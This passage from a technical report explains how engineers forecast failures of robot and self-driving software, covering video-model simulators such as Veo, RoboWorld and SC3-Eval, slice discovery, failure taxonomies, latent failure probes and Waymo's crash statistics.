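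The forecasts were accurate enough to guide training. The team collected about an hour of new demonstrations under each of the three changes that RoboART ranked as worst for the first policy: blue light, a blue background and the new table height. After further training, success under those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose by a factor of two to five under other colours of light and background, even though the team had collected no new demonstrations for them.

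Some of RoboART's errors could come from unrealistic edits. For example, the editor changes the lighting without changing the shadows, and an object added to two camera views may have a different shape in each. But when the team repeated the calculation with real photographs of the changed scenes, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, no better than before. This comparison is noisy because the team had only about 20 real photographs per change, but it provides no evidence that better editing alone would fix the forecasts.

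A more basic weakness is that a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene or fail in a familiar one. RoboART uses only the first moment of an attempt and can't detect changes invisible to a camera, such as a heavier object. It could also miss a policy's blind spots. Suppose a driving model doesn't register the flashing lights on a stopped school bus. Its embedding of the scene would be close to those of ordinary parked buses, so RoboART would predict success even though the car would drive past.

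The method also suits policies that fail often. For a robot that fails once in 10,000 attempts, the threshold would depend on the single most unusual of 10,000 photographs.

### Playing out the task in generated video

Google DeepMind's later evaluator, described in December 2025, simulates the whole attempt. The team further trained Veo 2, a general-purpose video model, on robot recordings to predict what a robot's four cameras would show after a given series of movements. The policy receives a picture and chooses its next movements, the video model generates the resulting views, and the policy responds to them. A person then watches the eight-second video and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

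The team creates a new scene by editing one photograph from the overhead camera and using another version of Veo to generate the other three views. This avoids building any digital objects. Unlike RoboART, the method can also show a policy starting well and going wrong later.

The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks. For the policy that did best under ordinary conditions, they also compared four kinds of change. The evaluator predicted that extra toys on the table, small or large, would matter least, a coloured cloth in the background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The real trials broadly matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. This is encouraging but weak evidence by itself, because two unrelated sets of four numbers would have a correlation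 at least that strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time.

The predicted success rates were again lower than the real ones, so a company couldn't use them directly to decide whether the robot was good enough.

The videos also helped explain some failures. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the arm instead reached for a banana, a more familiar object. OpenVLA-OFT made a similar mistake in the *LIBERO-Plus* tests.

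Generated video is especially useful for tests that would be dangerous to stage. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro select hazardous scenes in which neither the picture nor the request alone was enough to determine what was safe. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the simulated gripper touched a person's hand while reaching for the block. In another, the simulated robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

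Those two failures are real despite the simulator's faults. But the team doesn't report how many of the predicted hazards failed to appear on the real robot, or how many real ones the videos missed, so the examples don't show how reliable such a search is. The video model also made mistakes, and in one case an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

### Measuring mistakes in a ranking

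Several of these studies report a "mean maximum rank violation". It measures how much a company could lose by trusting the simulator's ranking. For each policy i, testers find every policy j that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to i, and note the largest real gap in success rate among those pairs. They then average these gaps over all n policies:

MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|,

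where R is the real success rate and a pair in the right order counts as zero. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Here is a made-up example:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 0.10 |
| B | 60% | 45% | 0.10 |
| C | 30% | 20% | 0 |

The simulator swaps A and B, which are 10 points apart in reality, so the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. Swapping A and C would raise it much more. Every simulated rate is too low, but this does not affect the MMRV. The Veo evaluator scored 0.06 on the four kinds of change, so it ranked some pairs wrongly, but the mistakes were small.

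### Larger comparisons in 2026

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human judge with a language model and ran far more simulated attempts. Each attempt started from the opening camera images of a real trial in RoboArena, a public comparison of robot policies, and lasted 30 seconds. Across eight policies and 4,186 attempts, the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The simulation took about 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

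Part of that success came from the scoring. The judge, GPT-4o, gave each attempt 0 to 5 points for progress instead of a pass or fail. If the robot picked up the right object and a video glitch then made it vanish, the policy kept its points for the pick-up. With pass-or-fail scoring, the rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922. Partial credit therefore improves the ranking, but the score is no longer an estimate of how often the robot completes the task.

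Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to place the robot in eight extreme settings, including a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility. Scores in these settings had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. They take this as a sign that the method could test policies before anyone sends a robot to such places. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary settings, and a simulator whose results were unaffected by the new surroundings would reproduce the same ranking. The result therefore shows only that the ranking stayed the same in simulation.

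In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) tried to keep simulated attempts from drifting away from the policy's commands. Their video model can also estimate the robot's movements from the generated frames. If that estimate differs too much from the movements the policy chose, the system ends the attempt before the error grows. Without this check, the correlation with real results fell from 0.929 to 0.871, and the rank violation rose from 0.119 to 0.151.

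The seven policies in that study cleared a table, and people judged separately whether the robot went for the right object, lifted it and put it in the right place. The correlation of 0.929 pools all three measures. Every policy did worse at placing an object than at reaching for one. A forecaster who knew only the average real success rate for each measure would have reached a correlation of about 0.76.

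In a more informative test from the same study, Tseng and colleagues checked whether the simulated robot failed in the same way as the real one. They classified each attempt as a success or by the first thing that went wrong. Their simulator matched the real category more often than three earlier simulators did, for successes and for all three kinds of failure. The kind of failure matters because a policy that picks the wrong object needs a different fix from one that drops the right object.

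*GigaWorld-1* examines why some generated worlds make better tests than others. It draws on a contest in which more than 100 teams submitted world models. People graded complete simulated attempts, each made up of 20 to 30 video segments, on whether the outcome matched the real one and how coherent the video was. Some standard measures of video quality were misleading. For example, models with more stable backgrounds tended to get worse grades (a correlation of −0.45), partly because a frozen picture has a perfectly stable background but doesn't show any of the robot's actions.

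Size was not a reliable guide either. After the same further training, a video model with 22 billion parameters scored lower on average than one with 2 billion that its developers had already trained on robot and driving footage. Many general video models also started well but got worse over 40 seconds, as the viewpoint drifted or objects lost their identity. Both results are reasons to test a simulator on complete tasks, because errors that change the outcome may not be visible in a short, attractive clip.

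### When generated robots succeed too often

The Veo evaluator underestimated robots' success rates, but many other simulators overestimate them. Contest models often did so in the closed-loop tests in *GigaWorld-1*. The project's own model came closer to the real rates, but its future work includes making predictions less optimistic about failures that depend on physical contact.

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this tendency "optimism bias" and attribute it to training data, because people who record robots mostly keep the successful attempts. A model trained on many videos of cups reaching a shelf may show the cup getting there even when the gripper lets go too early. The researchers tested for this bias by altering successful movements in six ways that should cause failure, such as a weak grip or an early release. The bias was widespread among the 12 model configurations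 they tested, and good picture quality did not prevent it.

*DreamTrue* shows that its baseline model overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which most needed attention. In a comparison with a conventional simulator, the line fitted to the baseline's results was y = 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true success rate and y is the predicted one. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would get a forecast of 91%, while one that succeeds 10% of the time would get 18%. Further training on altered actions cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

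In a harsher test, Xu, Hu and colleagues (*World Models Dream of Success*, 2026) altered successful movements in simulated household tasks and ran every altered version to see whether it failed. A world model then scored each attempt from its opening scene and planned movements, and a score above 0.5 counted as a prediction of success. On one group of tasks, the model predicted success for 80% of the 484 failed attempts but only 69% of the successful ones. Its AUROC was 0.495, so it distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

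The team then trained the model on altered attempts with confirmed outcomes. The share of failed attempts that it wrongly predicted would succeed fell to 30%, and to 38% on average across four training runs. The AUROC rose to 0.743. But it also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful attempts, up from 31%.

On another group of longer tasks, the same model mistook only 2.5% of failures for successes, because it predicted failure for nearly every attempt, including 99% of those that succeeded. Its warnings therefore gave almost no information about which attempts would fail. Tests for optimism in a simulator need to include successful attempts as well.

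Training on failures also helped with a real robot arm moving a cup. Over two rounds of tests, a video model trained further only on successes predicted an ending closer to success than to failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts. Two versions trained on confirmed failures made the same mistake on 10 and 12 of them. That is a large improvement, but a safety test that misses at least a third of failures would still make a dangerous robot look much safer than it is.

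### What a high correlation says about rare failures

Correlations of 0.9 and above mostly come from comparing policies that differ greatly in skill. In the *SC3-Eval* tests, the best policy put objects in the right place 45% of the time and the worst less than 1%. A simulator can tell those two apart without reproducing any failure that happens once in a thousand attempts.

Suppose eight policies have success rates spread between 10% and 90%, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of striking a person's hand. If the simulator never shows this happening, each simulated success rate is wrong by about a tenth of a percentage point. The correlation between simulated and real success rates stays almost perfect, although the simulator has missed the only failure that injures anyone.

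Rank violation has the same limitation. If one robot succeeds in 99.9% of attempts and another in 99.99%, the first fails ten times as often. A simulator that ranks them in the wrong order gets a rank violation of only 0.0009, which would round to zero in most tables.

The number of attempts limits these studies too. RoboWorld simulated about 520 attempts per policy. Even with a perfect simulator and no failures, by the rule of three, that many attempts would show only that a policy's failure rate was below about 0.6%. Computers can run many more attempts, but checking a very low simulated rate against reality would require the long physical test that the simulator was supposed to replace.

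Checking individual predicted failures takes much less work than checking the simulator's failure rate. If generated video shows a gripper touching a hand, a few attempts with a dummy hand can show whether the real robot does the same. The simulator then only has to suggest possible failures, and its failure rate doesn't have to be right. However, these checks don't provide an estimate of how many hazards remain undiscovered.

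### Waymo's generated roads

The most prominent example for driving is the Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026. Engineers can use it to change the weather, the road layout, the car's driving actions and the behaviour of other road users. They can also replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation that includes lidar data.

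Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, compared with nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads at the time of the announcement. The simulated scenes include a lorry facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac. The section on public roads discusses a recall involving flooding. The announcement shows videos of these scenes but gives no figures for predictive accuracy, such as how often the car's software does the same thing in a generated scene as in a matching real one, or whether collisions occur at similar rates.

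Such figures would be especially useful for scenes that the fleet has never recorded. The model's knowledge of these scenes comes from general video, and Waymo trained it to produce matching lidar data. A video of a flood shows what the water looks like, but not what a laser would measure at its surface. If the generated lidar data made the water look like solid road or a wall, the simulated car might respond very differently from a real one.

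Waymo could test whether generated video predicts its software's behaviour without having to wait for a crash. When its cars meet a rare situation for the first time, engineers could give the video model the first few seconds of the recording, generate the rest, and compare how the software behaves in the real and generated versions. A good match in many such cases would support forecasts for similar scenes, though forecasts for a tornado probably still couldn't be checked directly.

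### When the simulator has the same blind spots

The main objection to all these methods is that the simulator is itself a general-purpose model and may be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations as the policy, as Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*. Engineers can normally trust a simulator more than the policy they are testing in it, because they have checked its parts against physics or recorded data. When a model generates the simulated world, they need to validate the simulator as well as the policy.

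The problem concerns actions as well as scenes. Most driving footage shows people driving sensibly, so a world model's training data contains few examples of what follows a bad decision. A faulty policy makes such decisions, so the simulator is least reliable when the policy does something unusual, which is also when a tester most needs a correct answer.

This could make a forecast for a new site wrong. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of familiar scenes and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that the simulator reproduces 90% of the failures in familiar scenes but only 20% of those in unfamiliar scenes, and never shows a failure where the real robot would succeed.

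| | Unfamiliar scenes | Real failure rate | Simulated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old site | 1% of runs | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| New site | 20% of runs | 10.8% | 2.7% |

The simulator finds about two-thirds of the failures at the old site, where the company can compare simulated and real results, but only a quarter at the new site. A correction factor from the old site would raise the new site's forecast to about 4%, still far below the real rate.

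There is some evidence of a mild form of this effect. Tseng and colleagues trained their simulator on a task in which robots put utensils in a bin and rubbish in a trash can. They then tested it with the same table and objects but swapped the destinations. Each cell shows the correlation with real results, followed by the rank violation.

| | Simulator replays the real robot's movements | Policy reacts to the generated video |
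|---|---|---|
| Familiar task | 0.959 / 0.018 | 0.984 / 0.022 |
| Reversed task | 0.962 / 0.022 | 0.870 / 0.171 |

The simulator performed adequately on the reversed task when it only had to show the results of movements a real robot had made. It did much worse when the policy reacted to the generated pictures, so each error could affect the next movement. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the simulator working outside its training data. Only three policies did the reversed task, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But swapping two containers is a small change compared with moving a robot from a laboratory to a kitchen.

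These simulators can still be useful despite the objection, because a video model and a robot policy don't have exactly the same gaps. Veo learned from a very large amount of general video, so it may well predict correctly how scissors on a laptop look and behave, even if no robot demonstration includes them. Its success in predicting the effects of unfamiliar toys and backgrounds supports this. The two models seem more likely to share gaps about what happens when a gripper touches something, since both learn this largely from robot recordings, which contain few failures.

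Oefinger and colleagues propose that developers should have to show evidence in stages before anyone relies on a generated test:

| Level | What the developers must show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The generated world looks realistic and stays stable |
| 1 | Different actions lead to suitably different results |
| 2 | The predictions hold within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the simulator refuses cases outside them |
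| 3 | Testers can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure |
| 4 | Within the stated conditions, simulated results match real ones |

Oefinger and colleagues measured two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with better picture quality was worse at following driving commands. A developer who chose between them by appearance would have picked the less suitable simulator. The researchers have not yet shown that passing all five of their proposed levels is enough.

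Refusing unfamiliar cases may be the hardest requirement for a simulator to meet. SC3-Eval ends an attempt when the video and movements disagree, which is a step towards this, but the check might miss a simulated cup that follows the gripper perfectly when it should have slipped. Oefinger and colleagues say there is not yet a general way, across different kinds of robot, to define a simulator's limits and detect cases outside them. This gap is more serious when the search for failures is automated. Adaptive stress testing, for example, rewards any sequence that ends in a failure, so in a generated world much of its search could go towards finding glitches in the video.

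Xu and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by training on confirmed failures. The benefit partly carried over to tasks for which they had supplied no altered attempts. The AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on one such group and from 0.47 to 0.59 on another, but stayed near 0.49 on the longer tasks. When they left out one type of alteration during training, the improvement on that type was uneven. The repaired simulator is therefore most trustworthy for the kinds of failure that someone has already staged, which did not include a table at the wrong height.

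## Grouping failures into patterns and reading warning signs inside the model

Tests, simulations and trials give engineers a list of failed cases. Engineers can forecast from this list only if they state a condition that many of the cases share and check that it predicts new failures.

The check is necessary because failures can look alike without having a common cause. Suppose a car's software misses 10% of stop signs in every kind of weather. If 200 of 1,000 photographs of stop signs show snow, the software misses 20 snowy signs and 80 others. An engineer who looks only at the failures could group the 20 snowy ones together and see that the software is wrong on all of them, although snow makes no difference. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) uses stop signs in snow to show that a company that wrongly blames snow might delay its launch in snowy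 regions, or send cars there to collect more data, for no benefit.

### Slice discovery

Slice discovery is an automated search for slices in which a model does badly. With the check included, it has four steps:

1. Convert each test case into an embedding, so that similar cases have similar lists of numbers.
2. Group the cases by both their embeddings and the model's errors, so that some groups consist mostly of failures.
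3. Describe in words what the cases in each of these groups have in common.
4. Collect fresh cases that fit the description and measure how often the model fails on them.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automates the first three steps. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a general-purpose model that gives images and text comparable embeddings. To describe a group, it compares the group's average embedding with those of thousands of phrases and picks the closest phrase.

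Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of model and dataset with a known weak slice. It found 36% of the slices, while no earlier method found more than 23%. For photographs, its first choice of phrase correctly named the slice in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice. They warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

That warning looks justified. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) mislabelled some training images to give models blind spots, then measured how many of those blind spots each method found.

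| Method | Blind spots found in simple drawings | Blind spots found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

The methods did much worse on photographs, even under a more lenient standard. They also found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had several, partly because they tended to merge separate ones. On photographs, narrow blind spots such as "elephants with people" were harder to find than broad ones such as "zebras". This is a serious weakness for safety work, since a dangerous condition may well be a narrow combination, such as a school bus with its lights flashing in heavy rain.

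Johnson and colleagues measured the opposite error, calling a slice weak when it isn't. They showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students, who wrote down where they thought an object detector did badly. The researchers found enough new photographs to check 136 of the students' 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

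Only 51% of the descriptions were correct overall, with 73% correct for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random collections of errors. Groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to be real weaknesses. When a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups. Three students described each group, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the groups. Skipping the fourth step would therefore leave engineers with many false forecasts.

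### Descriptions that predict new failures

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) describes MultiMon, a method that includes testing on new cases. MultiMon searches a large collection of sentences for pairs that mean different things but have nearly the same CLIP embedding, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". An image generator that relies on CLIP will produce nearly the same picture for both, so at least one must be wrong. Tong and colleagues call this "erroneous agreement".

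GPT-4 read these pairs and proposed 14 general weaknesses, such as ignoring negation or quantity. It then wrote new pairs to test each weakness. For 12 of the 14, at least half the new pairs also had nearly identical embeddings. Five image generators made mistakes on 80% of MultiMon's new pairs, compared with 20.5% of pairs from a simpler method. When GPT-4 guessed CLIP's weaknesses without seeing any failed pairs, it named only two of the 14.

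These descriptions correctly identified conditions that later caused failures, which makes them successful forecasts of the least demanding grade. They don't cover how often users would ask for a picture that depends on a negation or a quantity.

Later methods mostly try to find slices that people can understand and act on. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises Domino and similar methods for producing groups of embeddings instead of recognisable concepts, and it looks for weaknesses in detecting individual objects within an image. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person confirm whether selected cases belong to a suspected slice. *HiBug2* (2025) labels cases with tags, such as an object's colour and pose, and looks for tag combinations with many errors. After one such slice was fixed, the model also improved on slices that shared some of its tags, so several slices may reflect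 the same fault.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a model that predicts recognisable concepts and bases its answer on them. Engineers can then tell whether the model gets a concept wrong or recognises every concept but fails on a rare combination, which affects how they fix it. A driving model that overlooks flashing lights needs to learn to recognise them, while one that recognises a bus, flashing lights and rain but fails when they appear together may only need more examples of that combination.

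*HiBug2* points out that the field still has no standard way to compare these methods, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weak slices.

### Failure categories from robot logs

Robots in use record video of their failures, often with no labels to explain what went wrong. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, sort these recordings by cause:

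1. Keep the frames around each failure that differ noticeably from one another.
2. Have a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, explain the failure.
3. Have a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, sort all the explanations into categories several times, using differently worded instructions, and merge the results into one list.
4. Assign each failure to the categories that fit, and flag any failure that fits none.

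The team first tried this on robots doing kitchen tasks, for which experts had already defined eight kinds of failure. A language model scored how closely the discovered categories matched these. Precision was 0.92 out of 1, meaning that each discovered category corresponded closely to an expert one, and coverage was 1.0, meaning that none of the eight was missing. When the method assigned individual failures to categories, its F1 score was 85.5%. F1 combines the share of its assignments that were correct with the share of all correct assignments that it made.

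The explanations were less reliable. As scored by a language-model judge, they agreed with the experts for 76% of simulated failures and 57% of real ones. The method can therefore produce a good list of categories from partly wrong explanations, but its count of failures in each category may be wrong.

Gupta and colleagues also applied the method to 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses involving human drivers. The categories, such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes, closely matched a US government classification of crashes. For a wheeled robot in simulated offices, the categories included thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged narrow gaps.

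The failure rate in a category depends on how often that category comes up, as well as on its share of all failures. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of runs, and 30% of those failures happen at glass doors. If it encounters a glass door in 3% of runs, its failure rate there is 0.30 × 0.02/0.03, or 20%. If it encounters one in 60% of runs, the rate is only 1%, half its overall rate. To calculate these rates, engineers need records of successful runs as well as failed ones.

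Even without rates, the categories helped predict individual failures. The team asked a vision-language model to watch a recording and warn of an approaching failure, with and without the list of categories. The table gives F1 scores for these warnings. The new settings were crash videos from another collection and an office building the robot had not been in before.

| | Familiar, without list | Familiar, with list | New setting, without list | New setting, with list |
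|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash videos | 54.1% | 71.4% | 69.6% | 77.9% |
| Office robot | 67.4% | 77.2% | 40.5% | 50.0% |

Two conventional classifiers, each trained on recordings from one of the familiar settings, scored 65.3% and 78.8% there but 25.2% and 22.4% in the new ones. General descriptions of failures therefore seem to carry over better than patterns learned from one set of images. But on the crash videos, the list gave an average warning of only 0.61 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 8.5 metres in that time, less than it needs to stop.

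The best evidence that the categories reflect real causes comes from training. The researchers collected more demonstrations in parts of the office with features such as blank walls and thin objects, and the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same amount of extra data from all over the office reduced it only to 34%.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations can be plausible but wrong, and that the same failures could support several different lists. The method also needs failures to analyse, so for a new job it would depend on records from an older job where failures had similar causes.

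### Warning signs inside a robot policy

A robot policy's internal activity may change before the robot's movements visibly go wrong. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from a larger model's internal numbers. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, by Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), presents a probe called VLA-TuG for two robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7.

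At each step, the probe combines the policy's current embedding with a summary of earlier ones. It produces a failure score and predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp. The team used a Gemini model to label 3,180 runs with the type and time of any failure. From each failed run, they trained the probe only on the steps before the failure, because later steps would teach it to recognise a failure that had already happened. Including the later steps made early warnings worse on LIBERO-X, the main set of simulated tasks.

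The table shows how well the probe predicted failures. The score is the percentage of failures it flagged before they occurred, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100, and random alarms at the start of each run would score about 20.

| What was new | Score on familiar tasks | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated task | 67.9 | 40.2 |
| Combination of skill, object and position | 67.0 | 47.0 |
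| Whole skill, such as stacking | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| Task for a real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 |

On a new skill, VLA-TuG improves on the best earlier method based on a learned probe, which scored 30.1. But on a real robot doing a new task, it did only slightly better than random alarms. On familiar real-robot tasks, its accuracy in predicting the kind of failure was 171% higher than always guessing the most common kind, but on new tasks it was only 8% higher.

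Podolinsky and colleagues choose the alarm threshold with a statistical method that limits both false alarms and missed failures. The method gives no threshold if the calibration runs don't support the requested limits, which happened in four to seven of 14 experiments, depending on the limits. When it did give a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks every time. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of experiments, and the limit on missed failures held in 57% to 90%. The limits are guaranteed only if the new runs resemble the calibration runs. Failure to find a threshold can show that a probe is too weak for familiar tasks, but a probe that gets a threshold may still fail on new ones.

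The two limits also determine how far an operator can trust an alarm. If a share π of runs fail, the probe catches at least a share β of the failures, and it raises false alarms in at most a share α of successful runs, then

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α].

With β at 80% and α at 10%, at least 89% of alarms are real when half the runs fail. When one run in 10,000 fails, that minimum drops to about one alarm in 1,250. Operators would soon learn to ignore such a detector, so it suits an unreliable robot better than one that rarely fails.

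### Detecting missed people

An object detector can miss a pedestrian and give no sign of uncertainty, which is called a silent failure. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, try to catch these failures by comparing the detector's internal activity with the embedding from DINO, a general-purpose image model. They train a small network to make the two match when the detector finds everyone in a picture and differ when it misses someone. The system rejects a picture if the two differ too much.

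On a standard collection of everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people across all pictures and 84.5% in the pictures the system accepted. The threshold allowed the system to reject 5% of the pictures in which the detector had found everyone. The detector hadn't changed, so the gain came entirely from rejecting difficult pictures. The detector still missed more than one person in seven in the accepted pictures, and a car would need a safe response whenever the system rejected a camera image.

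The same threshold worked much worse on unfamiliar kinds of picture. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds, including bad weather, cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which gives 85% for new kinds of picture as well.

The system still ranked unfamiliar pictures fairly well, with an AUROC of 80.3%, compared with 92.9% on familiar ones. A stricter threshold would therefore have helped, but choosing one would have required labelled pictures from the new setting.

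Zimmermann and colleagues also tried detectors that flag pictures unlike the training data. On familiar kinds of picture, these raised the share of people found to at most 65.5%, barely above the original 64.3%. Most of the misses were evidently in pictures that the detectors did not flag, a weakness RoboART shares.

### Agreement between models

In 2024, MIT researchers presented a way to assess a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a task for it. They train several slightly different versions of the model and check whether the versions represent the same image consistently, which MIT News' *How to assess a general-purpose AI model’s reliability before it’s deployed* compares to measuring consensus.

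The versions may arrange images in completely different ways, so their embeddings are not directly comparable. Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, compare each image's neighbours instead. For each version, they find the 100 reference images closest to the test image, then count how many the versions share. If one version places a fox among dogs and another among cats, they share few neighbours and the fox gets a low score.

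Training several large models is expensive, so a later version of the paper makes small random changes to a single model's parameters and compares the altered copies. On new collections of images, the scores always correlated positively with later performance, but only modestly, with Kendall's tau between 0.04 and 0.34. At those values, given two images, the method would correctly pick the one on which the model performs better in later tasks roughly 52% to 67% of the time.

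Consistent neighbours also don't guarantee a correct answer. Park and colleagues prove that an image's representation is reliable if one of its consistent neighbours is reliable. If every version has the same blind spot, the neighbours can be perfectly consistent and still misleading.

### Using run-time detectors to make forecasts

Engineers can run these detectors before deployment, on edited photographs, simulated runs or recordings from silent testing. The system that predicts missed people needs only a photograph. VLA-TuG reads a sequence of steps, so it needs a simulator or generated video in which the policy can act.

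The share of scenes with an alarm is not yet a failure rate. If the detector catches a share d of failures and raises false alarms in a share a of successes, a true failure rate r produces alarms in a share q = rd + (1 − r)a of scenes. Solving for r gives

r = (q − a)/(d − a).

Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and has a 10% false-alarm rate. If it raises an alarm in 24% of scenes from a new site, the estimated failure rate is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. But if it catches only 40% of failures at that site, the same alarm rate implies a failure rate of about 47%. The results for new robot tasks suggest such a drop is realistic. The company would need some real outcomes from the new site to correct for the drop.

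Rare failures would be lost among the false alarms. With the same detector, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would raise the expected share of scenes with alarms from 10% to only 10.007%. A tiny error in the assumed false-alarm rate would change that expected share more than the failures would.

Someone also has to choose the scenes. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) ask a general-purpose model to list dangers in advance, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". They compare this to failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail. Their program, FORTRESS, then flags a description of the surroundings if it is much closer to one of these dangers than ordinary safe descriptions are. It can recognise a person on a ladder as a hazard even if its safe examples include people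 and ladders separately.

With ten listed dangers and the best of three text-embedding models, FORTRESS reached 90% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) on data from a walking robot in a room under construction. The other two models scored 73% and 66%, although one of them had been the best on invented boat scenes, at 97%. A company with no failure data from its new site could easily choose the wrong embedding model. FORTRESS also classifies only the danger of the surroundings and does not predict whether a particular policy will make a mistake in them.

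Confident mistakes are the hardest to forecast with internal signals. If a driving model represents a school bus identically whether its lights are on or off, a probe that reads only that representation must give both scenes the same score. More training data for the probe would not help, because the representation doesn't contain the missing information. A second model such as DINO can supply it, but only if that model distinguishes the two scenes and the comparison between the models uses the difference.

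Engineers could look for such mistakes directly by adapting the method MultiMon used to find its sentence pairs, which was to search for cases where CLIP's embeddings were nearly the same but another model's were clearly different. They could search a fleet's recordings for pairs of scenes in the same way, then check whether the two scenes call for different actions. The search would miss any difference that both models ignore.

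## The record of driverless cars on public roads

Driverless taxis are the largest public test so far of whether companies can foresee how learned software will fail around people. Waymo's record in 2025 and 2026 is especially useful because its average performance was good, but some errors recurred after the company tried to fix them.

Waymo has made public only part of how its driving software works. In December 2025, it described its own large driving model. It had trained one part of the model using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to interpret rare and complicated scenes. Waymo also has the simulator based on Genie 3. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman, an outside safety expert, asks whether the recurring faults are a downside of switching to end-to-end machine learning.

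Waymo's recall reports describe what the cars did but don't identify the model responsible. They also mention features that engineers designed for a single purpose, such as keeping the cars from blocking buses. Waymo's record is therefore a good guide to how errors arise and persist in learned software that its makers update often, but a weaker guide to which errors a robot with a vision-language-action model would make.

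### The average and how Waymo calculates it

Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to Waymo's own analysis, the company's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June.

For these comparisons, Waymo uses the average crash rate of human drivers in the areas where it operates to estimate how many crashes they would have had over the distance its cars drove without a human driver. It compares that estimate with the number of crashes its cars had over that distance, whoever was at fault. In 2025, Waymo used human crash rates for surface streets, which exclude freeways.

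Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports that through March 2026 Waymo's cars had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance of about 220 million miles, a reduction of 82%. That means human drivers would have had about 862 injury crashes, and Waymo had about 155. If the human figure is exact, the true reduction is between about 79% and 85%, allowing for chance variation in Waymo's count.

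Waymo had 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a 94% reduction, which implies that it had about three. A count that small is compatible with a true reduction of 82% to 99%. At the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 270 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison of death rates.

Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. This limits what anyone can infer about other roads, but it doesn't invalidate the comparison on the mapped ones. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates also call the data incomplete.

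Crashes can also become more numerous while the crash rate falls. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

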